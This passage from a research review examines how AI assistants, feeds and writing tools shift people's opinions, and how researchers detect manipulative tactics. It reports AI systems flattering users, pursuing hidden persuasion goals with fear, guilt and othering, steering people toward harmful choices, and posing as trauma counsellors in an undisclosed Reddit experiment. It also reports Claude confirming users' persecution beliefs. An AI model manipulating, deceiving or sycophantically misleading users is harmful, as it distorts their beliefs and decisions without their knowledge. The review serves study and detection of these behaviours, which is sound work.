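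**From opinions to actions.** In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7. The AI was told to explain what a donation would achieve, an approach drawn from *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which tested eight strategies for getting people to sign petitions. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, that work found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be unrelated, and that fact-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to act. Opinion scores are therefore an unreliable guide to what people will do.

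### How long the effects last

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Rand told AFP that the figures were about half in Britain and a third in the United States. He pointed out that any effect after a month is unusual in this kind of research.

These effects fade more over longer gaps. Five to ten months after the conversation, 2,782 participants in the comparison with human experts rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the donors received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

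The remaining 1.9 points help to answer the objection that participants merely tell researchers what they seem to want to hear, since that sort of politeness is unlikely to last ten months. Nobody has established whether repeated conversations would stop the decay. These figures measure the effect of one conversation about an issue, or at most a few, whereas someone who talks to an assistant every week has the next conversation before the effect of the last has worn off.

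### What happens outside the survey

In all of these experiments, people were paid to engage with an argument. In daily life they can ignore it, and usually the conversation never starts. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* quotes a partner at a Democratic consulting firm who says the firm sent over 3 million text messages before the 2026 midterm elections, which led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2 conversations for every 100 texts. If each conversation moved a voter by 3.9 points, as in the American experiment, the average effect per text would be less than 0.05 points.

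Ordinary chatbot use offers more opportunities to influence people's views, but it is unclear how many. Surveys put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information between 8% and 40%, depending on the question, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Chatbots also don't usually tell people how to vote. When 160 users asked their own ChatGPT accounts about the 2026 elections, ChatGPT recommended how to vote in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

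The experiments compared below all took place in online surveys, and none measured whether people changed their minds while using a chatbot in ordinary life.

| Study | Setting | Exposure | Effect | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Online survey, UK policy issues | One conversation, about 9 minutes | About 9 points on average | 36–42% after a month |
| Lin and colleagues | Online survey, elections in three countries | One conversation, about 6 minutes | 1.5 to 3.9 points in the US, about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third after a month in the US |
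| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, attitudes | Online survey, UK policy issues | One conversation per issue, typically 14 minutes | About 13 points for AI, 4.7 to 9.7 for humans | 1.9 points for AI after 5–10 months |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, donations | Online survey with real money | One conversation, typically 10 minutes | 21 pence of £1 for AI, about 7 for canvassers | Not detectable after about 4.5 months |

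These figures estimate how a focused conversation affects someone who has one, not how AI will affect a whole population of users, many of whom may never have one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that exposure to digital content varies far more than its persuasiveness per exposure, so the number of people reached can matter more for mass persuasion. They also think conversations as long as those in their study would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

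How often the topic comes up is crucial here, because an assistant can't slip in an argument about immigration while someone is asking about pasta. As a rough approximation,

$$\text{average effect} \approx \text{share of people reached} \times \text{effect on those reached}$$

Suppose an operator had an assistant argue covertly for a policy over two months, and users' average agreement rose by 1 point. The argument might have reached only about 10% of users and moved them by 10 points on average, as a conversation in a survey might, or it might have reached everyone and moved them by 1 point on average. In the first case, the danger grows as soon as people discuss politics with their assistants more often, or an operator makes the assistant bring it up. In the second, more exposure would matter much less.

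The average alone can't distinguish these cases. Comparing participants who raised the topic with those who didn't wouldn't do so either, because people who like talking about politics differ from people who don't. A cleaner test would randomly vary how often the assistant brought up the topic.

*Just the Facts* found no clear difference when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them, so an assistant's openness about its aim may matter less than how often it gets to argue.

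An average effect of 1 point would also be hard to detect. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, a simple comparison of final answers would have a standard error (the typical size of chance variation in the result) of about 1.1 points, slightly more than the effect. Adjusting for people's earlier answers reduces that error, and reduces it more when their views are stable.

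A small average shift can still matter. If opinions on that scale follow a bell curve, a shift of 1 point would raise support from 50% to about 51.6%. A shift of 10 points would raise it to about 66%, but only among the people who had the conversation. The company behind a popular assistant could produce a 1-point shift across millions of people at once, which might be enough to change the result of a close election. However, opinions on one issue don't translate directly into votes, and rival systems might push the other way.

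Field evidence on covert influence is scarce, partly because it is hard to collect ethically. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment with undisclosed AI agents on a Reddit debating forum. The experiment ended early amid criticism that it was unauthorised. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics the agents used rather than how many people's views they changed.

### Changed opinions and changed values

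These studies measure agreement with a policy, preference for a candidate and small gifts of money. In Kanwal and Tran's terms, any of these could shift because a person's beliefs, $b_t$, changed while their preferences, $\theta_t$, stayed the same, much as a rent figure could reverse Dana's choice without changing her values.

The importance of information in these conversations suggests, but doesn't prove, that much of the measured effect is a change in factual beliefs rather than values. Hearing many facts about one side of an issue may also change which considerations seem important, and if that lasted, it would begin to look like a change in values. To distinguish the two, researchers could ask participants to rank what they care about, such as fairness or security, before and after the conversation. They could also correct the AI's false claims afterwards and see whether participants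 kept their new opinions. If they did, something other than belief in those claims would have to be sustaining those opinions.

Many voters seldom discuss politics with a chatbot, which gives it few chances to change their political views. Dana has little of that protection, because she brings up her career every week with an assistant that remembers what she said last time. The survey experiments give some idea of how one of these conversations might change her opinion of the job, but none of them measured how fifty would affect how much she cares about status.

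## Influence through ranking, suggested wording and agreement

Over fifty conversations, Dana's assistant ranks some job listings above others, offers to finish her sentences when she drafts an email, and tells her she was right to be annoyed with her boss. None of this gives her an argument she could inspect and reject, as a list of reasons for taking the job would. Researchers have tested all three kinds of influence, mostly using social media feeds and specially adapted chatbots and writing tools.

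### The order of a feed

A ranking system controls the order in which posts appear, and so which ones people see before they stop scrolling. A post's position in the feed is not an argument, even if the post contains one. To isolate the effect of the order, researchers have to change it for some users and not others, and for a long time only the platforms could do that.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange people's feeds on X (formerly Twitter) as they loaded. A language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*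 (2024), describes two parallel trials with 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. Each trial lasted ten days, with feeds unchanged for the first three. For the next seven, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feeds of a random group in one trial and added flagged posts to the feeds of a random group in the other. The control groups used the extension but kept their original feeds.

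Participants rated how warmly they felt towards people in the opposing party, from 0 to 100. Seeing fewer flagged posts raised the rating by 2.11 points (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and seeing more lowered it by 2.48 (0.17 to 4.79). Anger also changed by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 in short surveys inside the feed, but the survey after the trial detected no difference in either.

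Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. The comparison makes the changes sound more durable than anyone has shown them to be, because the final survey came the day after the trial ended. Besides reordering posts, the second trial added posts from other participants' feeds, so some people saw posts that X might never have shown them.

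Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. The experiment had 4,965 participants, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. In PsyPost's *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*, Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, puts the effects on opinion at 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, which is small by the usual conventions.

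Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had little effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them after it was turned off, which probably explains the result. A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral baseline for someone who has used the algorithmic one, because the algorithm helped choose the accounts that appear in it.

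This may also explain why earlier experiments found so little. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a related experiment that reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation. But the participants had already been using the algorithmic feeds, so the experiments could have missed an effect from years before. The platforms and the elections also differed, which could explain the contrast equally well.

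None of these trials can measure how ranking changes what people choose to post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises the possibility that people write more angry posts if a feed rewards them, and that everyone then sees those posts, including the control group.

### Words offered to a writer

Suppose Dana starts an email to her parents about the job, and her writing assistant suggests ending the sentence with "and it's too good an opportunity to turn down". The suggestion makes a claim but presents it as the rest of her own thought. The system controls only the next few words, and she is free to delete them.

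Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) was the first large experiment on suggested wording. In it, 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society, some with a language-model assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Independent judges then rated the opinions in the posts, and the writers took a survey about their own attitudes. The opinions in the posts and the attitudes in the survey both moved towards the assistant's side. The survey result matters more, since a writer in a hurry might accept a sentence without believing it. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that the assistant also heavily influenced people who spent several minutes on their paragraphs, so haste can't fully explain the effect.

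A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Naaman and others, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, tested whether the suggestions work simply by giving people information. The abstract, in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues*, describes two experiments with 2,582 participants. Biased suggestions that appeared while people wrote changed their attitudes more than similar suggestions shown as static text. Since the content was similar, something about receiving it while writing must have added to the effect.

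The only figure for the size of autocomplete's effect on opinions comes from a weak source, a news aggregator's summary of a study. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a plausible explanation. Writers who work with an AI assistant shift from searching their memory for ideas to judging and developing the ideas on the screen. Dana might reject the suggested phrase "too good an opportunity to turn down" and write something more measured, but she would still be writing about the opportunity. Without the suggestion, she might have begun with how often she could visit.

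In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues also warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they began and others just afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told PsyPost, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, that the failure of the advance warning had surprised the team. These results don't rule out other kinds of warning, such as a label on each slanted suggestion instead of a general notice at the start.

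Suggested wording can also mislead the people who read it. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 others judged the writers from the text. Writers came across as more opinionated and more competent when they used AI. The writers objected to many of the distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even after learning about them. When the researchers trained reward models to reduce the distortions that writers disliked, writers became less willing to accept the text, so a developer who went by acceptance rates would keep the distortions.

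### Advice that takes the user's side

A sycophantic assistant can influence users through its verdict on them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) use "social sycophancy" to mean affirming people's actions and self-image, as opposed to agreeing with a factual claim. They gave 11 language models, all available by August 2025, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models said, on average, that the poster was not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

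The researchers then ran two experiments on how this affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four such conflicts and read an AI response that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. For a random half, the researchers instructed the model to treat the person's actions as justified, and for the rest, as unjustified.

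| Outcome, sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic AI | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right (1–7 scale) | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1–7 scale) | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in the AI's morality | 6% higher | 9% higher |
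| Stated likelihood of using it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

"Repair" combined three statements: that the person should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. These are intentions, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone later apologised. The "dependence" in the title is based on what people said after a single session about future use.

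The experiment also compared an AI that agrees with one that disagrees, without a neutral chatbot or a group that simply thought the matter over, so some of the 1.04-point difference may come from the critical version lowering people's opinion of their own conduct. Because the real conflicts were deliberately ambiguous, nobody can say which version left people with the more accurate view. The experiment does show that an assistant's verdict can move people's judgement of themselves by about a point on a seven-point scale in one conversation.

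Experiments by Rathje and others help with the missing baseline. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) reports that short political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots tended to make people less certain than before.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic responses mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's point of view. This exploratory analysis suggests that the responses influence people partly by changing what they pay attention to. If Dana complains about her boss and the assistant sympathises without asking what the boss might have been dealing with, she has less to consider, even if everything the assistant says is true.

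### Whether any of this changes values

Nobody has shown that any of these influences produces a lasting change in values. The sycophancy experiments measured people's views at the end of one session. When the first co-writing study was published, its researchers were still investigating how long the effect lasts.

The seven-week trial on X found effects on people's views of current issues but none on which party they identified with. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to change. The shift in which issues people prioritise is not necessarily a change in values. Someone who sees more posts about crime may name crime as a priority because it is on their mind, without caring more about safety than before.

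Even the lasting effect in that trial may come from the accounts users followed rather than from a change in their values. In Kanwal and Tran's notation, the list of accounts someone follows belongs to the state of the world, $x_t$, while values belong to $\theta_t$. The algorithm changed users' lists, and the accounts on them kept supplying the same kind of posts. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by resetting some users' lists and seeing whether their opinions drifted back.

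It's also unclear how these effects add up over time. If opinions shifted by 0.1 standard deviations every seven weeks, the total after a year would be about 0.74, a large shift. If the effect levelled off after the first few weeks, the total would still be 0.1. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, and neither can data from users who had been on the algorithm for years, because they chose it themselves.

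In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot asked people to judge whether sets of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then showed them a biased AI's answer. Over 300 trials, people's judgements became more biased. This is good evidence that repeated exposure can pass a system's bias to its users, but the study measured judgements about faces rather than values. *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) followed 27 users of Snapchat's chatbot for four weeks, but the study was small and qualitative, so it can't isolate the chatbot's effect.

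A direct test would measure people's values before and after random assignment and again some months later. Measuring values in this setting is feasible. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the basic human values expressed in the feeds of 715 X users with the values those users said they held. They studied this match at only one time, but researchers could ask the same questions about values in a longer trial.

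### Memory, warmth and personalisation

Morrin and colleagues, mainly psychiatrists and neuroscientists at King's College London, propose how slow change might happen. They started from reports of people who developed delusions during long conversations with chatbots. They presume such cases are rare, though nobody has the data to confirm this, and suspect that many more users experience "epistemic drift", a gradual shift in what seems true or plausible.

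In their account, what a chatbot says works as testimony, and its effect depends on how much weight the user gives it. They call this weight "precision". A standard formula for combining two estimates conveys the idea:

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \frac{p_0\,\mu_0 + p_a\,m}{p_0 + p_a}$$

Here $\mu_0$ is what the person believes now, $m$ is what the assistant implies, and $p_0$ and $p_a$ are the weights the person gives to her own view and the assistant's, respectively. Say Dana rates her boss's unfairness at 30 out of 100 and the assistant's remarks imply 70. If she gives her own view three times the weight of the assistant's, she moves to 40. If she gives both views equal weight, she moves to 50.

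The "dials" are product features that might raise $p_a$. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations may seem more reliable and more like a person. A warm assistant may seem more dependable, and one that adapts to the user may choose arguments that suit her outlook. An assistant with memory may also keep repeating what Dana told it in the first week. If she counts the remark as new evidence each week, then at the original weights she would reach about 61 after ten weeks without learning anything new about her boss.

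Morrin and colleagues present all of this as a hypothesis. They predict that deeper memory and certain personas will make people grow convinced faster and look at less contrary evidence. They also predict that training a chatbot to challenge users in a measured way will make beliefs easier to revise. They leave open whether these effects would appear in a single conversation or only over extended use. In the clinical cases, heavy use at night could also be a symptom of a delusion that is already developing, rather than a cause of it.

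The evidence on warmth is mixed. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) that training models to be warm makes them less accurate, but this finding concerns what the models say, not how far people believe it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined conflicts, a friendly style didn't change how far people thought they were in the right. A student experiment by Oleksa with 108 participants found no sign that a warm chatbot made people follow its advice more closely, though a study that small could easily miss a modest effect. The effects of memory and personalisation over months remain largely untested. Morrin and colleagues point to a longer randomised trial by Kirk and others, which adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The trial measured attachment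 and beliefs about AI, and the same method could in principle test the other predictions.

### Why asking people doesn't work

Asking users whether they noticed these influences may not reveal them. In the 2026 co-writing study, most people who saw biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and PsyPost reports that most of them completely disagreed that it had affected their thinking. Naaman, who worked on both co-writing studies, told AIhub that writing with an assistant feels like expressing one's own thoughts with some help.

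In the re-ranking trials on X, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, and others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. The 74.2% includes the control groups, whose feeds hadn't changed, so we can't tell from it exactly how many people missed a real change. A real change would probably have been hard to notice, though, because users can't see the order their feed would otherwise have had.

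The sycophancy experiments give the clearest reason to distrust self-report. Participants described the sycophantic AI as "objective" and "fair", and Cheng and colleagues detected no difference in how often they said such things about the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions. If people are equally likely to call advice objective whether or not it flatters them, a developer who surveyed users about bias would learn almost nothing about sycophancy.

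People can be unaware of an influence without being manipulated. Those whose feeds contained fewer hostile posts probably didn't notice the change either, and many would have been glad of it. Awareness may not protect people, since the warned writers shifted as much as the others. To call that manipulation, anyone who thinks manipulation must be hidden would have to argue that the warned writers still missed the bias in particular sentences.

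## Detecting manipulative tactics in what a system says

Because users often don't notice that an AI system has influenced them, researchers also study the system's messages. They look for manipulative cues, which are identifiable tactics such as false urgency or an appeal to guilt. Researchers usually choose the tactics, label example messages by hand, and test whether a language model can apply the same labels. They then use that model to count the cues in a large set of messages, and check whether the cues predict changes in people's views.

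Researchers at Google DeepMind went through all five steps with Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 participants in total.

### Eight cues and an automatic judge

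Akbulut and colleagues chose eight cues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The examples in the table are invented.

| Cue | What the message does | An example for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or makes one up | "If you stay, you'll be unemployable by forty." |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes someone feel they are acting badly | "After all they've done for you, you'd let them down?" |
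| Othering and maligning | Gives an out-group bad traits or unfair blame | "The people who stay there have given up." |
| Doubt in one's environment | Undermines trust in other people or institutions | "Your parents will never be honest with you about this." |
| Doubt in one's perception | Undermines trust in one's own memory or judgement | "You were never happy there. You only think you were." |
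| False promise | Offers an unlikely reward that the speaker can't guarantee | "You'll be running the department within a year." |
| Social pressure | Pushes someone to conform to a group | "Everyone at your level has moved by now." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Presses for a quick decision | "This offer will be gone by tonight." |

A language model then judged whether each response contained each cue. On clear examples, which outside experts had labelled, it was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of its flags were correct.

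The judge did much worse on borderline cases. For each cue, the researchers took up to 100 responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged and had two people label each one. The judge's accuracy against those labels was only 57.3%. Since this set contained no obviously innocent messages, the figure probably understates how well the judge does on ordinary text.

The human labels were also unreliable. Experts relabelled a small sample, and the researchers measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and the lay labellers. Akbulut and colleagues think the judge may identify the cues more consistently than lay people do. But 0.15 is still very low, so it seems safer to conclude that people don't yet agree on what counts as a cue in hard cases.

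The disagreement arises partly because many cues depend on facts outside the message. Without information about the size of a danger, for instance, a judge can't determine whether a message exaggerates it.

### Cue counts and changed minds

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health experiments, they chose between two invented food supplements. They then either talked to Gemini for at least five turns or read a set of information cards. Afterwards, they gave their view again.

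In the policy experiments, the control cards gave either six arguments for a proposal or six against it. These experiments therefore compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading, and can't show how either compares with balanced information.

The researchers gave the model one of two kinds of instruction, both of which included a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal. Under explicit steering, they also told it to use specific manipulative cues. Under non-explicit steering, they did not tell it to use the cues, and they told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

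The judge counted cues only in the policy conversations, because the researchers had tested it only on policy. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, and othering.

The 8.8% comes from conversations in which the model had a hidden goal, so it doesn't estimate the rate in everyday use. The researchers also generated conversations in which another language model played the participant. When Gemini only had to help this simulated person decide, the judge found cues in 1.9% of responses. When Gemini had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, the rate rose to 22.3%. The increase suggests that having a hidden goal makes a model use these tactics more, though some of it may be false alarms, since one-sided argument is more likely to produce borderline cases.

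The next table shows how often people's views moved in the direction the cards or the model argued for. "Switched sides" covers people who started on the other side. "Strengthened" covers people who started neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. The percentages come from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Subject and outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
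|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance, switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health, switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

In the policy experiments, explicit steering more than tripled the share of responses with cues but made no detectable difference to how many people changed their views. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a system uses manipulative tactics (propensity) doesn't consistently predict how far it changes beliefs or actions (efficacy). Cue counts relate to harm to the process of deciding, while belief changes are a rough guide to harmful outcomes, so a developer that based its risk threshold on only one of these measures could miss the other kind of harm.

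In finance, explicit steering strengthened more people's views than non-explicit steering did, and in health it got more people to switch sides. Nobody counted cues in those conversations, so it isn't clear whether the extra effect came from the eight tactics or from something else that changed with the instructions.

In the health experiments, the model under non-explicit steering surprisingly strengthened people's views less often than the cards did (odds ratio 0.73, 95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.93). An odds ratio below 1 means that the odds of strengthening a view were lower with the model than with the cards. The cards presented their arguments as reviews by people who had tried the supplements, which may have made them unusually convincing, so this result doesn't show that the model had no influence. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about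 health than about the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious.

Akbulut and colleagues also compared policy conversations with and without particular cues. Beliefs changed more in conversations with othering or doubt in one's environment, and less in those with appeals to fear or guilt. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The model may also have used fear and guilt mainly when people were already resisting. To find out whether a cue works, researchers would have to add it to randomly chosen conversations.

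Results also varied by country, with participants in India differing from those in the UK or the US on 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, the Indian participants were more likely to take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus, but less likely to strengthen their views. A test with British or American participants may therefore be poor evidence about users elsewhere.

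### How the list of tactics affects the result

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, also found that a model can steer people without instructions to use particular tactics. They asked 233 people to imagine making a choice, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with a conflict with a close friend. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three versions of GPT-4o:

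- A neutral version had instructions to help the user.
- A second version had a hidden goal of steering the user towards a particular harmful option.
- A third version had the same hidden goal and a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial choices, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the hidden goal alone, 59.6% with the added tactics and 28.3% with the neutral version. In the emotional choices, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral version in the financial choices, which would make the effect smaller but still large.

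Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people. But the instructions for the version without the list of tactics still awarded it points for steering the user to a harmful option, and told it to reason about the user's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. Each group also had only about 40 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the tactics.

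The version with the list mostly used pleasant tactics. "Pleasure induction" appeared in 45.8% of its responses about emotional choices, and guilt trips in 5.1%. None of Google DeepMind's eight cues covers charm or flattery, so a judge looking for those eight would probably have missed much of what this version did. The list may also have made the manipulation easier to notice. In the financial choices, 28.9% of people who talked to that version mentioned signs of a hidden motive unprompted, compared with 13.2% for the version with only a goal.

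A list of manipulative tactics can also be too broad. *How Far Did They Go?* used another language model to label 1,532 comments by 33 undisclosed AI accounts from the University of Zurich experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The system behind the accounts had drafted 16 replies to each post and used language models to pick the best one. It had also inferred users' age, gender, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts to tailor some of the replies.

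Of the comments, 93.3% contained disagreement or correction, 74.8% cited an outside source such as a law or study, and 43.8% used a vivid case to suggest that something was common. These percentages measure a style of argument more than manipulation. People post on r/ChangeMyView so that others will disagree with them, and citing a study is usually a good way to argue.

The 42.9% of comments in which an account claimed an identity are more troubling. Some accounts said they were trauma counsellors or trauma survivors. A sentence like "I work with trauma patients" may be honest when a counsellor writes it but is false when a language model writes the same words, so a detector would have to know who wrote them.

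Two people checked the model's labels for the third of the study that covered errors of reasoning, such as treating a vivid case as typical. Each person's agreement with the model was about 0.9 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, as with Krippendorff's alpha. That is much higher than Google DeepMind's result on hard cases, but the two people were marking the model's answers as right or wrong, which probably made them more inclined to agree with it. The researchers had also used the two people's comments on the same examples to improve the model's instructions, and they describe the accuracy figures as an upper bound. The analysis didn't test whether any of the tactics changed people's minds.

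### Rare cases and false alarms

Manipulative cues were common in Google DeepMind's experiments because the researchers had given the model a reason to use them. In ordinary use, manipulative conversations may be rare. If they are, most of the conversations that even an accurate detector flags will be innocent.

As an illustration, suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is manipulative. A detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of manipulative conversations, and 99% specificity, meaning it correctly passes 99% of innocent ones. Of 100,000 conversations, 100 are manipulative, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 innocent conversations, which is 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, or about 8%. In general, if $p$ is the share of conversations that are manipulative,

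$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

The raw count of flags would also exaggerate the problem, because the detector flags about 1.1% of conversations when only 0.1% are manipulative. Raising specificity to 99.9% would make about 47% of flags correct, while raising sensitivity to 100% would barely increase that share. The detector could still help choose which conversations a person should review, but it would be a poor basis for automatically blocking messages or accusing a company of manipulation.

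Anthropic has looked for rare problems in real conversations with its chatbot, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They used software to classify conversations and summarise groups of similar ones, so that researchers could study patterns without reading users' chats.

They didn't look for manipulation as such. They looked for "disempowerment potential", which has three forms:

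- **Reality distortion.** The conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that intelligence agencies are following them.
- **Value judgement distortion.** The user hands moral judgements to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion.** The user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

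Claude Opus 4.5 rated each form as absent, mild, moderate or severe. Reality distortion was the form most often rated severe, in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two were each rated severe at rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

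The researchers also looked for signs that this potential had been realised. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one. In 0.018%, they had taken an action that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such cases for value judgements, but users may not notice this kind of change in themselves or return to the conversation to mention it.

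Users usually asked for the judgments or wording Claude gave them, such as whether they were in the wrong or what to write, and they seldom pushed back. They also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. On most philosophical accounts, giving someone a verdict they asked for isn't manipulative in itself, though they may still deliberate less for themselves as a result.

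The severe rates are sensitive to false alarms. The 0.076% of all conversations rated as severe reality distortion comes to about 1,140 conversations. A first filter passed 110,233 conversations to the main classifier, so wrongly giving that rating to just 1% of them would account for nearly all of the 1,140. The validation was too small to rule this out. It compared Claude's ratings with one person's on 50 conversations, and 74% matched exactly and 96% were within one level. Even with no false alarms in those 50, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%.

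It is unlikely that all the flags were mistakes, because the group summaries describe specific and consistent behaviour, such as Claude telling users that their stories of persecution were "CONFIRMED". In a separate test, the first filter also wrongly dropped about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues say their figures are not precise estimates and may not apply to other assistants.

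They also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, and found that the share with moderate or severe potential rose. The cause is unclear. Users may, for instance, have left less feedback about basic mistakes as models made fewer of them, which would make personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

### What cue detection misses

None of the eight cues covers leaving something out, so a message can mislead people without containing any of them. If the assistant gives Dana six true reasons to take the job and leaves out three true reasons to refuse it, a judge may find no false urgency, guilt or fear. Such omissions could easily matter. Google DeepMind's information cards contained only arguments for one side of a policy question, and 31% of the people who had started on the other side switched after reading them.

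To detect an omission, a judge would need to know what a fair answer would have included. For a medical treatment, doctors could list the main risks and benefits. For Dana's choice, the list depends partly on what she cares about, which an assistant with an interest in the outcome could also influence.

Some patterns also appear only across many messages. In Anthropic's data, conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion usually escalated, as users built on each confirmation and sought another. The judge in Google DeepMind's study scored one response at a time, and a judge without the previous four messages might rate a mild compliment in the fifth as harmless.

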